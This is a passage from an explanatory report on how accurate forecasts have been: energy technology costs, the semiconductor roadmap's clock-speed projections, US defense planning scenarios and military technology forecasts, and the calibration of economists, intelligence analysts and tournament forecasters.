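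The choice between a time trend and Wright's law will matter more as solar and wind power mature. At current growth rates they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* forecasts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the time trend continues, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment. Forecasts that use Wright's law can also differ from each other. For electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* reports that defensible models with the same learning rate gave materially different cost projections, depending on the assumptions about how learning spreads between regions and designs.

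### Experts against trends

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Jing Meng and three co-authors, 2021) compared models that extrapolate past trends with expert judgment. It checked forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' medians were usually closer to it. Both methods' medians were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an institute involved in the work.

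Meng and her co-authors studied only six technologies, all in energy, over horizons of at most ten years, and they do not conclude that models are always better. They think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector during those years and lowered many costs at once. If so, the six results are not independent.

Solar experts were too cautious even about distant dates. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 of them about future panel prices. The experts' answers suggested that some type of panel would very likely reach $1.20 per watt by 2030, but only 7 gave better-than-even odds of reaching $0.30 by then. Panels were already below $1.20 in 2013 and below $0.30 in 2023. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to data up to 2013, gives about a 75 percent chance of a price below $0.30 in 2030, though its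 data included five more years of falling prices than the experts had seen.

Wind experts made a similar mistake. By 2020 they had cut the cost forecasts they made in 2015 by about half, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Fear of ridicule may be one reason. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much.

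Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for decades. Geothermal power may be another case. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) estimate that costs rose about 20 percent with each doubling of capacity, with a range of 3 to 41 percent. Developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first, and each site needs its own design. A 2024 IEA report based on expert opinion projects that costs could fall by as much as 80 percent by 2035. New drilling methods could break the old trend, but Mueller and colleagues think that rapid worldwide cost declines are unlikely.

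### A trend that flattens

The cost of wind power shows how a trend can slow gradually. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* splits the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen about 12 percent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen.

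If the two parts of the cost start out equal and only one falls, by 4 percent a year, the total falls 2 percent in the first year. After 20 years it is falling only about 1.2 percent a year, because most of what remains is the part that doesn't change. For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never fall much below $35, a floor that a forecaster would miss by extrapolating only the total.

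They also report that forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method have so far typically stayed within their 95 percent ranges. That is encouraging, but a 95 percent range ten years ahead is very wide, and Farmer helped develop the method.

### The chip industry's roadmap

From 1992, American chip companies, later joined by companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, published a roadmap of the technology they would need over the next 15 years. The 2001 edition of the ITRS describes it as the industry's "best current estimate", but it was also a set of targets. It lists what engineers would have to develop for the industry to stay on Moore's law and marks in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. It also warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to come true.

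The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* projected clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, which had been doubling about every two years. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) shows the figures from the 2001 edition. The right-hand column is calculated from the 2007 edition, which started at 4.7 gigahertz (GHz) and allowed an increase of at most 25 percent per chip generation, taken here as three years.

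| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.3 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz |

Intel's 3.8 GHz processor, released in November 2004, came within about 5 percent of the three-year forecast. But according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, commercial processors had not doubled that speed ten years later, so the projection for 2013 was at least two and a half times too high. Engineers outside the roadmap made the same error. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a textbook chapter written when the fastest chips ran at just over 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years.

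The main cause was power. Faster chips with smaller transistors leaked more current and produced more heat, and by 2007 the industry had accepted a practical limit of about 120 watts per processor. The other cause was that designers had little room left to reduce the work done in each cycle. Kahng explains that such reductions had produced about half of the past gains in speed, and smaller transistors the other half.

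Yet over the same years the roadmap underestimated how fast chip features would shrink. The 1999 edition scheduled 130-nanometer features for 2002 and 100-nanometer features for 2005. Semiconductor Digest reports that manufacturers reached 130 nanometers a year early and that the 2001 edition moved the 100-nanometer date up to 2003. Companies may have tried to beat the schedule because their competitors could read it too, in which case the roadmap influenced the trend it was forecasting.

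Transistor counts also kept growing, and by 2016 a single chip could hold 15 billion transistors, according to *Looking to the Future* (2024). Someone who extrapolated transistor counts in 2001 would have done far better than someone who extrapolated clock speed, although both trends had long histories and depended on the same shrinking transistors.

### Trend breaks

There were warnings before clock speeds stalled. In 1999 Fred Pollack of Intel showed a chart comparing the heat density of processors with that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle. The 2001 roadmap had already slowed the projected doubling of clock speed from every two years to about every three, and later to about every five. The forecasters knew the trend was in trouble and still greatly overestimated the clock speeds engineers could reach.

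Forecasters also predict breaks that don't happen. The roadmap forecast that the shrinking of memory chips would slow from a two-year cycle to a three-year one after 2001. Kahng reported this forecast with the comment "so we have said before". The warning about feature size proved wrong, although the one about clock speed was right.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast ranges allow for breaks in trend, because some of their 53 technologies had clear breaks and the resulting errors made the ranges wider. The ranges give a reasonable estimate of how often costs will be far from the trend, but they don't show when a particular trend will end. The 5 percent chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is useful to an investor choosing among many technologies. To judge a single trend, the investor also needs to know what is driving it and which part of the system will reach its limit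 first.

Even when a trend holds, it doesn't determine how people will use the results. Chip designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip instead of making a single core faster. They also got less out of each transistor. Kahng cites a rule of thumb that a new processor design takes up two to three times the area of the old one but performs only about 50 percent better. Someone who correctly forecast the number of transistors in 2016 would still have had to forecast separately how fast a computer would run.

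## How often did defense planners foresee the wars and weapons that came?

Defense ministries buy ships, tanks and aircraft that take years to develop and stay in service for decades, so they have to forecast whom they will fight and which weapons will exist. American planners have mostly failed to foresee their country's wars. Forecasts of weapons technology have scored much better, although the grading was lenient.

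### How planners choose which wars to prepare for

The US Defense Department decides how many troops and weapons it needs partly by testing its forces against a few imagined wars, called planning scenarios. According to *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019), planners choose scenarios that fit the government's strategy documents. Each scenario specifies details such as the enemy, the terrain, the warning time and how US forces would fight. Analysts then test a proposed force against it, and any shortfall becomes an argument for more troops or different weapons, within the limits of the budget.

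Detailed scenarios are slow and expensive to produce, so the department relies on a few, and officials become reluctant to question their assumptions. Mazarr and colleagues don't consider the process broken, because it makes leaders test proposed forces against concrete problems. But they warn that planners can start treating these illustrative scenarios as the full range of future wars.

In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff measured most investments against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, according to *Driving in the Dark* (2011) by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. They reasoned that a force able to stop the Soviet Union could handle any smaller war. In 1993 the Defense Department adopted a standard based on two major cross-border invasions resembling the 1991 Gulf War, according to CSBA, a Washington think tank. One was in Korea and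 the other in the Persian Gulf, but Danzig cites a critic's complaint that planners assumed the same enemy forces and the same short warning time for both.

Planners may choose a scenario because the war would be hard to win, even if they think it unlikely, so a planning scenario is not quite a modal forecast. These scenarios still determine what the military buys, so it is fair to ask how well the resulting forces suited the wars that came.

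### Three plans and the wars that followed

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the US Army was preparing for one contingency, a third world war against the Soviet Union. Its planners expected to hold out with air and sea power while the country mobilized, and then to send a ground force of several million overseas. Instead, the Army had to fight almost at once, with the troops it had, in a war with limited aims.

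The second case is the Pentagon's planning guidance for fiscal years 1994 to 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992) called it the first major revision of US security strategy since the Cold War. Planners had replaced the single global war with several regional ones. Green Left's *US in search of new enemies*, a hostile account in an activist newspaper, lists them:

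- a second Iraqi invasion of Kuwait
- a North Korean attack on South Korea
- both of these at the same time
- a Russian attack on Lithuania
- a coup in Panama that threatened the canal
- a coup in the Philippines that endangered American residents

A seventh scenario imagined the rise of a hostile new superpower.

None of these happened by 1999. American troops went instead to Somalia in December 1992, before the planning period began, and to Haiti in 1994. The United States also bombed Serb forces in Bosnia in 1995 and Serbia in 1999.

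That none of the scenarios happened is weak evidence against the planners. If each of the six distinct scenarios had a 10 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, there would be a 53 percent chance that none of them did. The Black Vault's *Defense Planning Guidance, 1994-1999*, a page on the declassified text, also reports that the planners called the scenarios "illustrative, not predictive or exhaustive". Stronger evidence against them is that no scenario on the list resembled the peacekeeping and humanitarian missions that took up much of the decade.

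The United States later fought one of the enemies on the list, Iraq, but the war was very different from the planned one. The guidance set a goal of winning a war in Southwest Asia within 100 days of the decision to deploy, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a policy research group. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and defeated its regular army well within that time, but they then fought an insurgency and did not leave until the end of 2011.

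In 2002 the Army published a plan for the force it wanted by 2015. Danzig quotes an Army officer, Eric Hollister, who found that the plan never mentioned insurgencies or operations after the main fighting, and did not address homemade roadside bombs. From summer 2005 to spring 2008, these bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq. The Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles built to withstand them. Some older equipment suited the war by luck. Designers had expected the Abrams tank to fight in Germany at ranges of about 800 meters, but its gun was accurate to 3 kilometers, which helped in the open country of Iraq. However, the tank also burned a lot of fuel, which was hard to deliver there.

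Danzig adds other developments that American planners in 1990 did not anticipate, including the breakup of the Soviet Union, the rapid rise of China and the attacks of September 11, 2001. He also cites a failed prediction by two historians who studied such failures. In the introduction to their 1996 book on how armies in the 1920s and 1930s misjudged the next war, they wrote that no clear threat to the United States was likely in the foreseeable future and that defense spending would steadily erode.

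In a 2011 speech to Army cadets, Defense Secretary Robert Gates described how well the military had predicted where it would fight next since Vietnam. "We have never once gotten it right", he said, listing Grenada, Panama, Somalia, the Balkans, Haiti, Kuwait and Iraq, among others (The Washington Times, 2011). He meant that nobody had known a year beforehand that the country would be fighting there. He exaggerated in the case of Iraq, because the Pentagon had begun planning the 2003 invasion in late 2001.

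### Deterrence and small samples

Preparing for a war may prevent it. Cancian (2022) writes in *Forecasting the World of 2030-2040* that a country deters the wars it is ready for and ends up fighting the others. In October 1994, for example, Iraq moved troops toward Kuwait but pulled back after the United States sent forces to the region. This was close to the first scenario in the 1992 guidance, and American preparations may have kept it from going further.

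Unlike coal plants and birth rates, enemies react to what planners prepare for, so deterrence can make good forecasters look bad. Suppose planners correctly identify the most likely war, which has a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years, and four other wars each have a 10 percent chance. If preparation has no effect, the planned war accounts for three-sevenths of the expected wars. If preparation cuts the planned war's chance to 5 percent, that share falls to one-ninth, although the planners' judgment was just as good. Enemies can also look for weak points that a plan neglects, which makes the unplanned wars more likely.

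But while deterrence can explain why the wars planners prepared for didn't happen, it doesn't explain why their plans left out Somalia, the September 11 attacks or the Iraqi insurgency. And because no one can measure how many wars American preparations prevented, a planner could cite deterrence to excuse almost any record.

The evidence comes mostly from one country and a few wars. Danzig's list of surprises is a collection of failures, so it can't show how often planners were right. He calls the list merely illustrative. For systematic evidence he relies on Philip Tetlock's long study of experts' political and economic forecasts, which did not test war plans.

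The problem doesn't seem peculiar to the United States. A RAND brief on wars between great powers finds that predictions about who would fight, how long the war would last and what the world would look like afterward were often wrong. Danzig also cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who found that bond prices didn't drop significantly in the weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Investors had discussed a European war for decades but didn't foresee this one.

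The cases justify giving a low probability to any particular war that planners prepare for. They don't give a usable hit rate, because nobody has listed every planning scenario by a fixed rule and checked what followed. A planning list can also be any length, and a longer one would contain more of the wars that came.

### Forecasts of weapons for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts of warfare in 2020 that were published from 1990 to 2000. The forecasts came from five groups of sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army study, and a novel by the former Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements from these sources, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided." They left out naval weapons, air-only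 weapons, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four assigned to each. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a complete working system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit, from about 0.2 for "somewhat true" to 0.8 for "mostly true". Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

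The average score was 0.76, but there are several ways to count. The first row below is calculated from Kott and Perconti's counts.

| What counts as a correct forecast | Share of the 81 |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely true | 69–73% |
| Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| At least half true | 81% |
| Names a direction in which research has advanced and is still active | 89% |

Kott and Perconti's 2025 summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. A stricter definition would lower the figure slightly.

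Partial credit made little difference, since 71 of the 81 statements scored either 0 or 1. The definition of arrival probably mattered much more. A technology counted as having arrived if a single qualified system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had bought it. Kott and Perconti defend this rule by arguing that armies often wait for a war before fielding a new weapon, so adoption would reflect politics as well as technology. The rule makes sense for a research manager, but a general who needs the weapon in 2020 would want a different test.

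Like Kahn and Wiener's, the forecasts also had a deadline but no earliest date, so a device that appeared in 2001, or was already being tested when the forecaster wrote, would count as a hit. Mullins required long-range events to happen near the predicted date and found a hit rate of 36 percent. Fye and colleagues used a similar window and found 14 percent for forecasts more than ten years ahead. Kott and Perconti contrast their own result with that 14 percent, but much of the gap could come from the different rules for counting hits.

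Some of their choices made the test harder. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. They also published two years before the deadline, which left time for a few more forecasts to come true. The set also includes contradictory forecasts. O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020, while Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft. These forecasts could not both be entirely true, so such disagreements lower the average.

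The 89 percent figure is the weakest of the four. Kott and Perconti judged the forecasts themselves, and they counted a forecast weapon that didn't exist as a success if people were still making progress on it. A forecast of rail guns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force, would presumably have passed in 2018, but the US Navy canceled its rail gun program in 2021.

As in civilian forecasts, information technologies did best. Forecasts about sensing scored 0.95 on average, those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and those about command and control 0.81. Forecasts about protection and vehicles scored about two-thirds, and those about weapons fired at visible targets only 0.50. Overall, the 38 information forecasts averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a hit, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. With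 a stricter cutoff that excludes half-true forecasts, it would arise about once in 30 times. The better record of information forecasts is the study's most convincing result because it agrees with the findings of Albright and of Fye and colleagues.

The study's largest gap is that it left out weapons nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and call failing to predict a weapon as serious as a false prediction, because a country that doesn't anticipate an enemy's weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. They also had some reason to want the forecasts to score well, since one was chief scientist and the other director of the Army's research laboratory, and they conclude that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

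### Optimism about new weapons

Forecasts about particular weapons programs have often been wrong. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, compares promises that officials and contractors made about new weapons with what followed. In 1966 the secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defense system. The military opened one site to defend its missile silos in 1975, and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack.

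The Airborne Laser, a laser mounted on a Boeing 747 to shoot down missiles just after launch, had similar backing. A secretary of the Air Force suggested it might belong with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The program ended in 2011, after Gates objected that a fleet of such planes would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. Forecasters could therefore have been right that engineers would build a powerful airborne laser but wrong that the military would want it.

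Some promises failed because officials ignored how the enemy would respond. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, and officials expected a lasting lead. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

The article attributes this optimism partly to incentives. Program managers compete for money, and a modest forecast is less likely to win it. Military culture also rewards a "can-do" attitude. RAND found that managers of Future Combat Systems, an Army project for a network of new vehicles, drones and sensors, felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. The Army canceled the project after spending at least $19 billion.

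The article also describes a technology that was underestimated. In 1977 US government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it. Portable military receivers still weighed 8 kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, but today nearly every US military vehicle, aircraft and ship depends on GPS. This pattern fits Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law would also help reconcile these failures with Kott and Perconti's high scores over 20 to 30 years. But "short run" and "long run" have no fixed length, so almost any history can be made to fit. The article's examples are also selected from famous programs, so they can show that optimism is common but not how common.

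### Planned and actual cost and schedule

The same programs show how far budgets and timetables can slip. The Navy spent about $500 million on the rail gun over fifteen years and got no usable weapon. Future Combat Systems cost at least $19 billion and was also canceled. Both programs were supposed to produce a working system, so a percentage overrun would understate how far they fell short.

Such cases can't establish a typical overrun, but officials with access to the whole portfolio described a general problem. In a 2006 report cited by Danzig, the House Armed Services Committee said that rising costs and longer schedules were leaving the military with fewer, more expensive weapons. In 2010 the Pentagon's chief buyer complained that even its simplest programs had schedules of 10 to 15 years. Kott and Perconti put the time from concept to first operational use at about two decades for major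 programs.

Long schedules also make the war forecasts matter more, and a program that takes 20 years depends on a much harder forecast than one that takes five. According to a 2006 review that Danzig quotes, the department often changed its description of the threat while a weapon was still in development. The finished weapon then failed tests based on the new threat, and engineers had to rework it, which added cost and delay.

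### Preparing to be wrong

Danzig accepts that planners will keep predicting and should try to do it better. He mainly argues that they should also buy equipment on the assumption that their predictions will fail. He thinks testing forces against more scenarios helps but isn't enough. In its 2010 review, the Pentagon used three combinations of scenarios, including major stabilization missions and wars against one or two regional aggressors, and admitted that real missions would go beyond them.

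He recommends shortening the time between an idea and a finished weapon, and leaving choices such as software until late in development. He also wants factories that can switch products quickly, as car plants do. He argues that officials now treat an unresolved choice as a weakness in a program because it makes budgets less accurate and contracts harder to compare.

Danzig would accept weapons that perform somewhat worse in the expected war if they are more useful in other wars. The F-22 fighter excels at a narrow mission but is hard to adapt, while the B-52 bomber is essentially "a flying box" that has carried weapons its designers never imagined. He also suggests building some equipment to last only a few years, so that the military can replace it as conditions change. This would mean paying for new designs more often but would save on maintenance and refurbishment.

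Planners can sometimes avoid having to forecast. Detectors for biological attacks look for a list of known germs, so an attacker could evade detection by modifying one. Danzig proposes testing the blood of police officers and firefighters as they come off shift to see whether many are fighting an infection of any kind. This would remove the need to guess the germ but require routinely testing thousands of healthy people.

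His last proposal is to pay for competing designs. When the military bought bomb-resistant vehicles, the Army wanted one weighing 40,000 pounds for Iraq, while the Marines wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds that their helicopters could lift. Commanders in Afghanistan, who needed to cross rough terrain, might have preferred something in between, and the variety gave them more options. The drawback is that the department must start more programs than it can finish and cancel some, which critics will call waste.

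Mazarr and colleagues identify a broader cost of hedging. A force that must do well in many possible wars needs more of everything, and planners who worry about every threat can end up spending heavily on implausible ones. As a cheaper first step, Mazarr and colleagues recommend having a small team constantly sketch rough new scenarios, so that leaders can choose a few for detailed study.

The choice between a specialized and an adaptable force depends on how likely the planned war is. Suppose a specialized force would score 100 in the planned war and 40 in any other, and an adaptable force would score 75 in both. The specialized force has the higher expected score only if the planned war has more than a 58 percent chance of being the one that comes. Few planners could honestly claim that much confidence in a scenario 20 years away. This comparison leaves out deterrence, though. If the specialized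 force makes the planned war less likely, it may be worth buying even though it will probably fight in a different war.

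## When forecasters state a probability, how often are they right?

Most base cases carry no probability, so nobody can test their calibration. But economists, intelligence analysts and volunteers in forecasting tournaments have put probabilities on many thousands of forecasts. The economists were right less than half as often as they expected, the volunteers nearly as often as they expected, and a group of Canadian intelligence analysts more often than they expected.

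### Economists

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' forecasts since 1968. The survey asks for probabilities as well as single figures (Clements, Rich and Tracy 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). An economist might give a 20 percent chance that the US economy will grow by 1 to 2 percent, a 55 percent chance that it will grow by 2 to 3 percent, and divide the other 25 percent among the remaining ranges. Her modal forecast is growth of 2 to 3 percent, with a stated confidence of 55 percent.

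Campbell and Moore scored 16,559 probability forecasts by economists. On average the economists were 53 percent confident, but they were right only 23 percent of the time, according to The Irish Times (2024). When they put all the probability on one range, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

On a bell curve, a range centered on the forecast holds 53 percent of the probability if it extends 0.72 standard deviations each way, and 23 percent if it extends 0.29. By this rough measure, the economists' errors were about two and a half times as large as their probabilities implied.

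Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports little sign of optimism in economists' forecasts, some of which were too high and others too low. The economists put too much probability close to the answer they thought most likely, which psychologists call overprecision. Moving all their forecasts up or down wouldn't have fixed this, but wider ranges would have. More experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, which offset the gain.

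Forecasts made in the same quarter tend to be wrong together, but a few unusual years would not be enough to produce a 30-point gap over half a century.

How well the economists judged their uncertainty also depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. Marco Del Negro of the New York Federal Reserve examined the survey's answers from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). On the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, he reports that economists' stated uncertainty roughly matched their errors up to a year ahead but not beyond. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* says that economists overestimated their likely errors for forecasts less than three months ahead, and that their longer-range errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty. That ratio fits the rough estimate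 above, but Slashdot applies it to forecasts two to four quarters ahead, which conflicts with the bank's account.

Overprecision is common outside economics too. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges meant to contain the truth 90 percent of the time do so as little as 50 percent of the time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts gave ranges that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the eventual figures, such as deaths by the end of the year. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The experts forecast only four quantities from a single pandemic, but laypeople did worse on the same questions. EIA's side cases and the UN's old population variants contained the outcome even less often, though neither agency had said how often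 they should.

Writing out probabilities may make people more confident. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) asked people to predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and had some of them spread probability over the possible answers. Doing so usually increased overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence, as it had in earlier research.

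### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. One analyst, for example, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts recorded these probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and their managers reviewed them. Experts from outside the unit later judged the outcomes.

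In 94 percent of cases the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent, meaning that they had rated an event as more likely than not and it happened, or had not and it didn't. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The average score can be split into three parts:

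Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

The outcome variance depends only on the share of events that happened and is highest when that share is half. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that didn't, and calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For the Canadian analysts, variance minus discrimination plus calibration error was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

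Calibration alone doesn't show skill. Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that if every game has a winner and a loser, someone who gives every team a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing. The Canadian analysts did far better, since their forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variance in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240).

The forecasts were well calibrated, but the stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. They were underconfident by 7.6 points on average, so with a hit rate of 94 percent, their average confidence must have been about 86 percent.

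Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by making each probability f more extreme, using the formula fᵃ/(fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ). With a = 2.2, which worked best, a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92 percent, and the typical gap falls to 4.2 points. They chose a to fit the same forecasts, and they warn other agencies not to copy the correction before studying their own records.

The questions may have been easier than the outcomes suggest. The outcome variance of 0.240 means that the split between events that happened and events that didn't was about 60 to 40, so guessing the more common answer each time would have been right about 60 percent of the time. But some forecasts said that something would *not* happen, so an analyst could have scored well by predicting that things would stay as they were, and the 60 to 40 split wouldn't reveal it.

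Mandel and Barnes returned to the question in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which drew on 3,622 forecasts. They were able to score 2,013 of these by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The scored forecasts were also well calibrated and underconfident, and Mandel and Barnes found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

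The main results of the 2014 study leave out forecasts that were too vague to score. About 16 percent of all forecasts had no numerical probability, and about 20 percent of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. Adding either group back, with reasonable guesses for the missing values, raised the Brier score to at most 0.097, which is still good.

### Tetlock's experts and the forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock began studying political experts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected more than 27,000 predictions, according to Macmillan Learning's *Economic Hindsight*, and found that the experts were persistently overconfident.

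Popular accounts often make Tetlock's experts look worse than they were. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* says that the experts had trouble beating "dart-tossing chimpanzees" and that attentive newspaper readers outperformed them. A later paper that Tetlock co-wrote says only that people forecasting outside their own field were as accurate as the specialists. Mandel and Barnes add that the experts beat undergraduates, though the better statistical models beat them all.

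The Canadian analysts were much better than Tetlock's forecasters at telling which events would happen. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best of Tetlock's forecasters. They were only somewhat better at judging how sure to be. Mandel and Barnes say that the analysts' typical calibration gap was a quarter smaller than in Tetlock's study, which would put the gap for Tetlock's experts at about 17 points. The two groups' errors in confidence also went in opposite directions.

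In 2011 a US intelligence research agency started a tournament in which research teams recruited people to forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzes three years of data from one team, the Good Judgment Project. Its 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The agency left out questions whose answers seemed more than 90 percent certain.

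Moore and colleagues tested modal forecasts directly by checking whether the outcome a volunteer rated most likely in each forecast happened. The volunteers were 65.4 percent confident on average and right 63.3 percent of the time. They were most overconfident when they claimed certainty, as they did in 7.8 percent of forecasts. Those forecasts came true only 84 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for forecasts made with 95 percent confidence.

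Moore and colleagues also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of the individuals and some of the teams an hour of training. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution.

| Group | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
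| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly made people less confident, and teamwork mostly made them more accurate. One hour of training halved overconfidence for the following year among people working alone. Neither additional years in the tournament nor higher self-rated expertise improved calibration.

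Volunteers could change a forecast whenever they liked, and questions stayed open for 114 days on average. As the closing date approached, the volunteers' hit rate and confidence both rose. The worst forecasts were near-certain ones made early on. Because everyone could update, the experiment can't show how much frequent updating helped.

*Predicting progress*, a three-year tournament with 520 people, found that those who recognized the limits of their knowledge updated more often and set better-calibrated ranges. This is a correlation, and general carefulness may explain it. Seeing other people's varied predictions did not improve accuracy in that tournament. In the Good Judgment Project, team members not only shared their forecasts but also had to explain their reasons and challenge one another.

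### When are forecasters overconfident?

The three sets of scored forecasts differ in several ways at once.

| Forecasters | Confidence | Hit rate | Type of question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economists | 53% | 23% | Which of several ranges |
| Tournament volunteers | 65% | 63% | Mostly yes or no |
| Canadian analysts | about 86% | 94% | Yes or no |

The hit rates aren't comparable, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and much less often when there are many ranges to choose from. The gap between confidence and hit rate is more informative, but it also depends on how difficult the questions are. A forecaster who is right 94 percent of the time can be overconfident by at most 6 points, even if she always claims certainty, while one who is right 23 percent of the time can be overconfident by up to 77. Mandel and Barnes wrote in Policy Options that it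 is "difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time".

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on their harder forecasts than on their easier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. They were also more cautious about questions that mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes think this was because the analysts had to defend their judgments to managers and skeptical officials, whereas Tetlock's experts knew he would analyze their forecasts anonymously and in bulk.

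Feedback probably matters as well. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews earlier research and reports that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they receive consistent and detailed information about their errors, and that experience is not enough. Moore and colleagues note that Tetlock's experts lacked timely feedback, practice, training in probability and rewards for accuracy. The tournament offered all of these. Yet the economists in the Philadelphia survey also learn how the economy turned out, and they are among the most overconfident forecasters on record. One likely reason is that the growth figure shows an economist whether she was right, but she would have to score many of her forecasts together to learn whether those she made with 53 percent confidence came true 53 percent of the time.

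How far ahead forecasters look seems to matter mainly beyond a year. Mandel and Barnes found no difference in underconfidence between forecasts of up to six months and those of six months to about a year, but Del Negro found that economists became overconfident when they looked further ahead.

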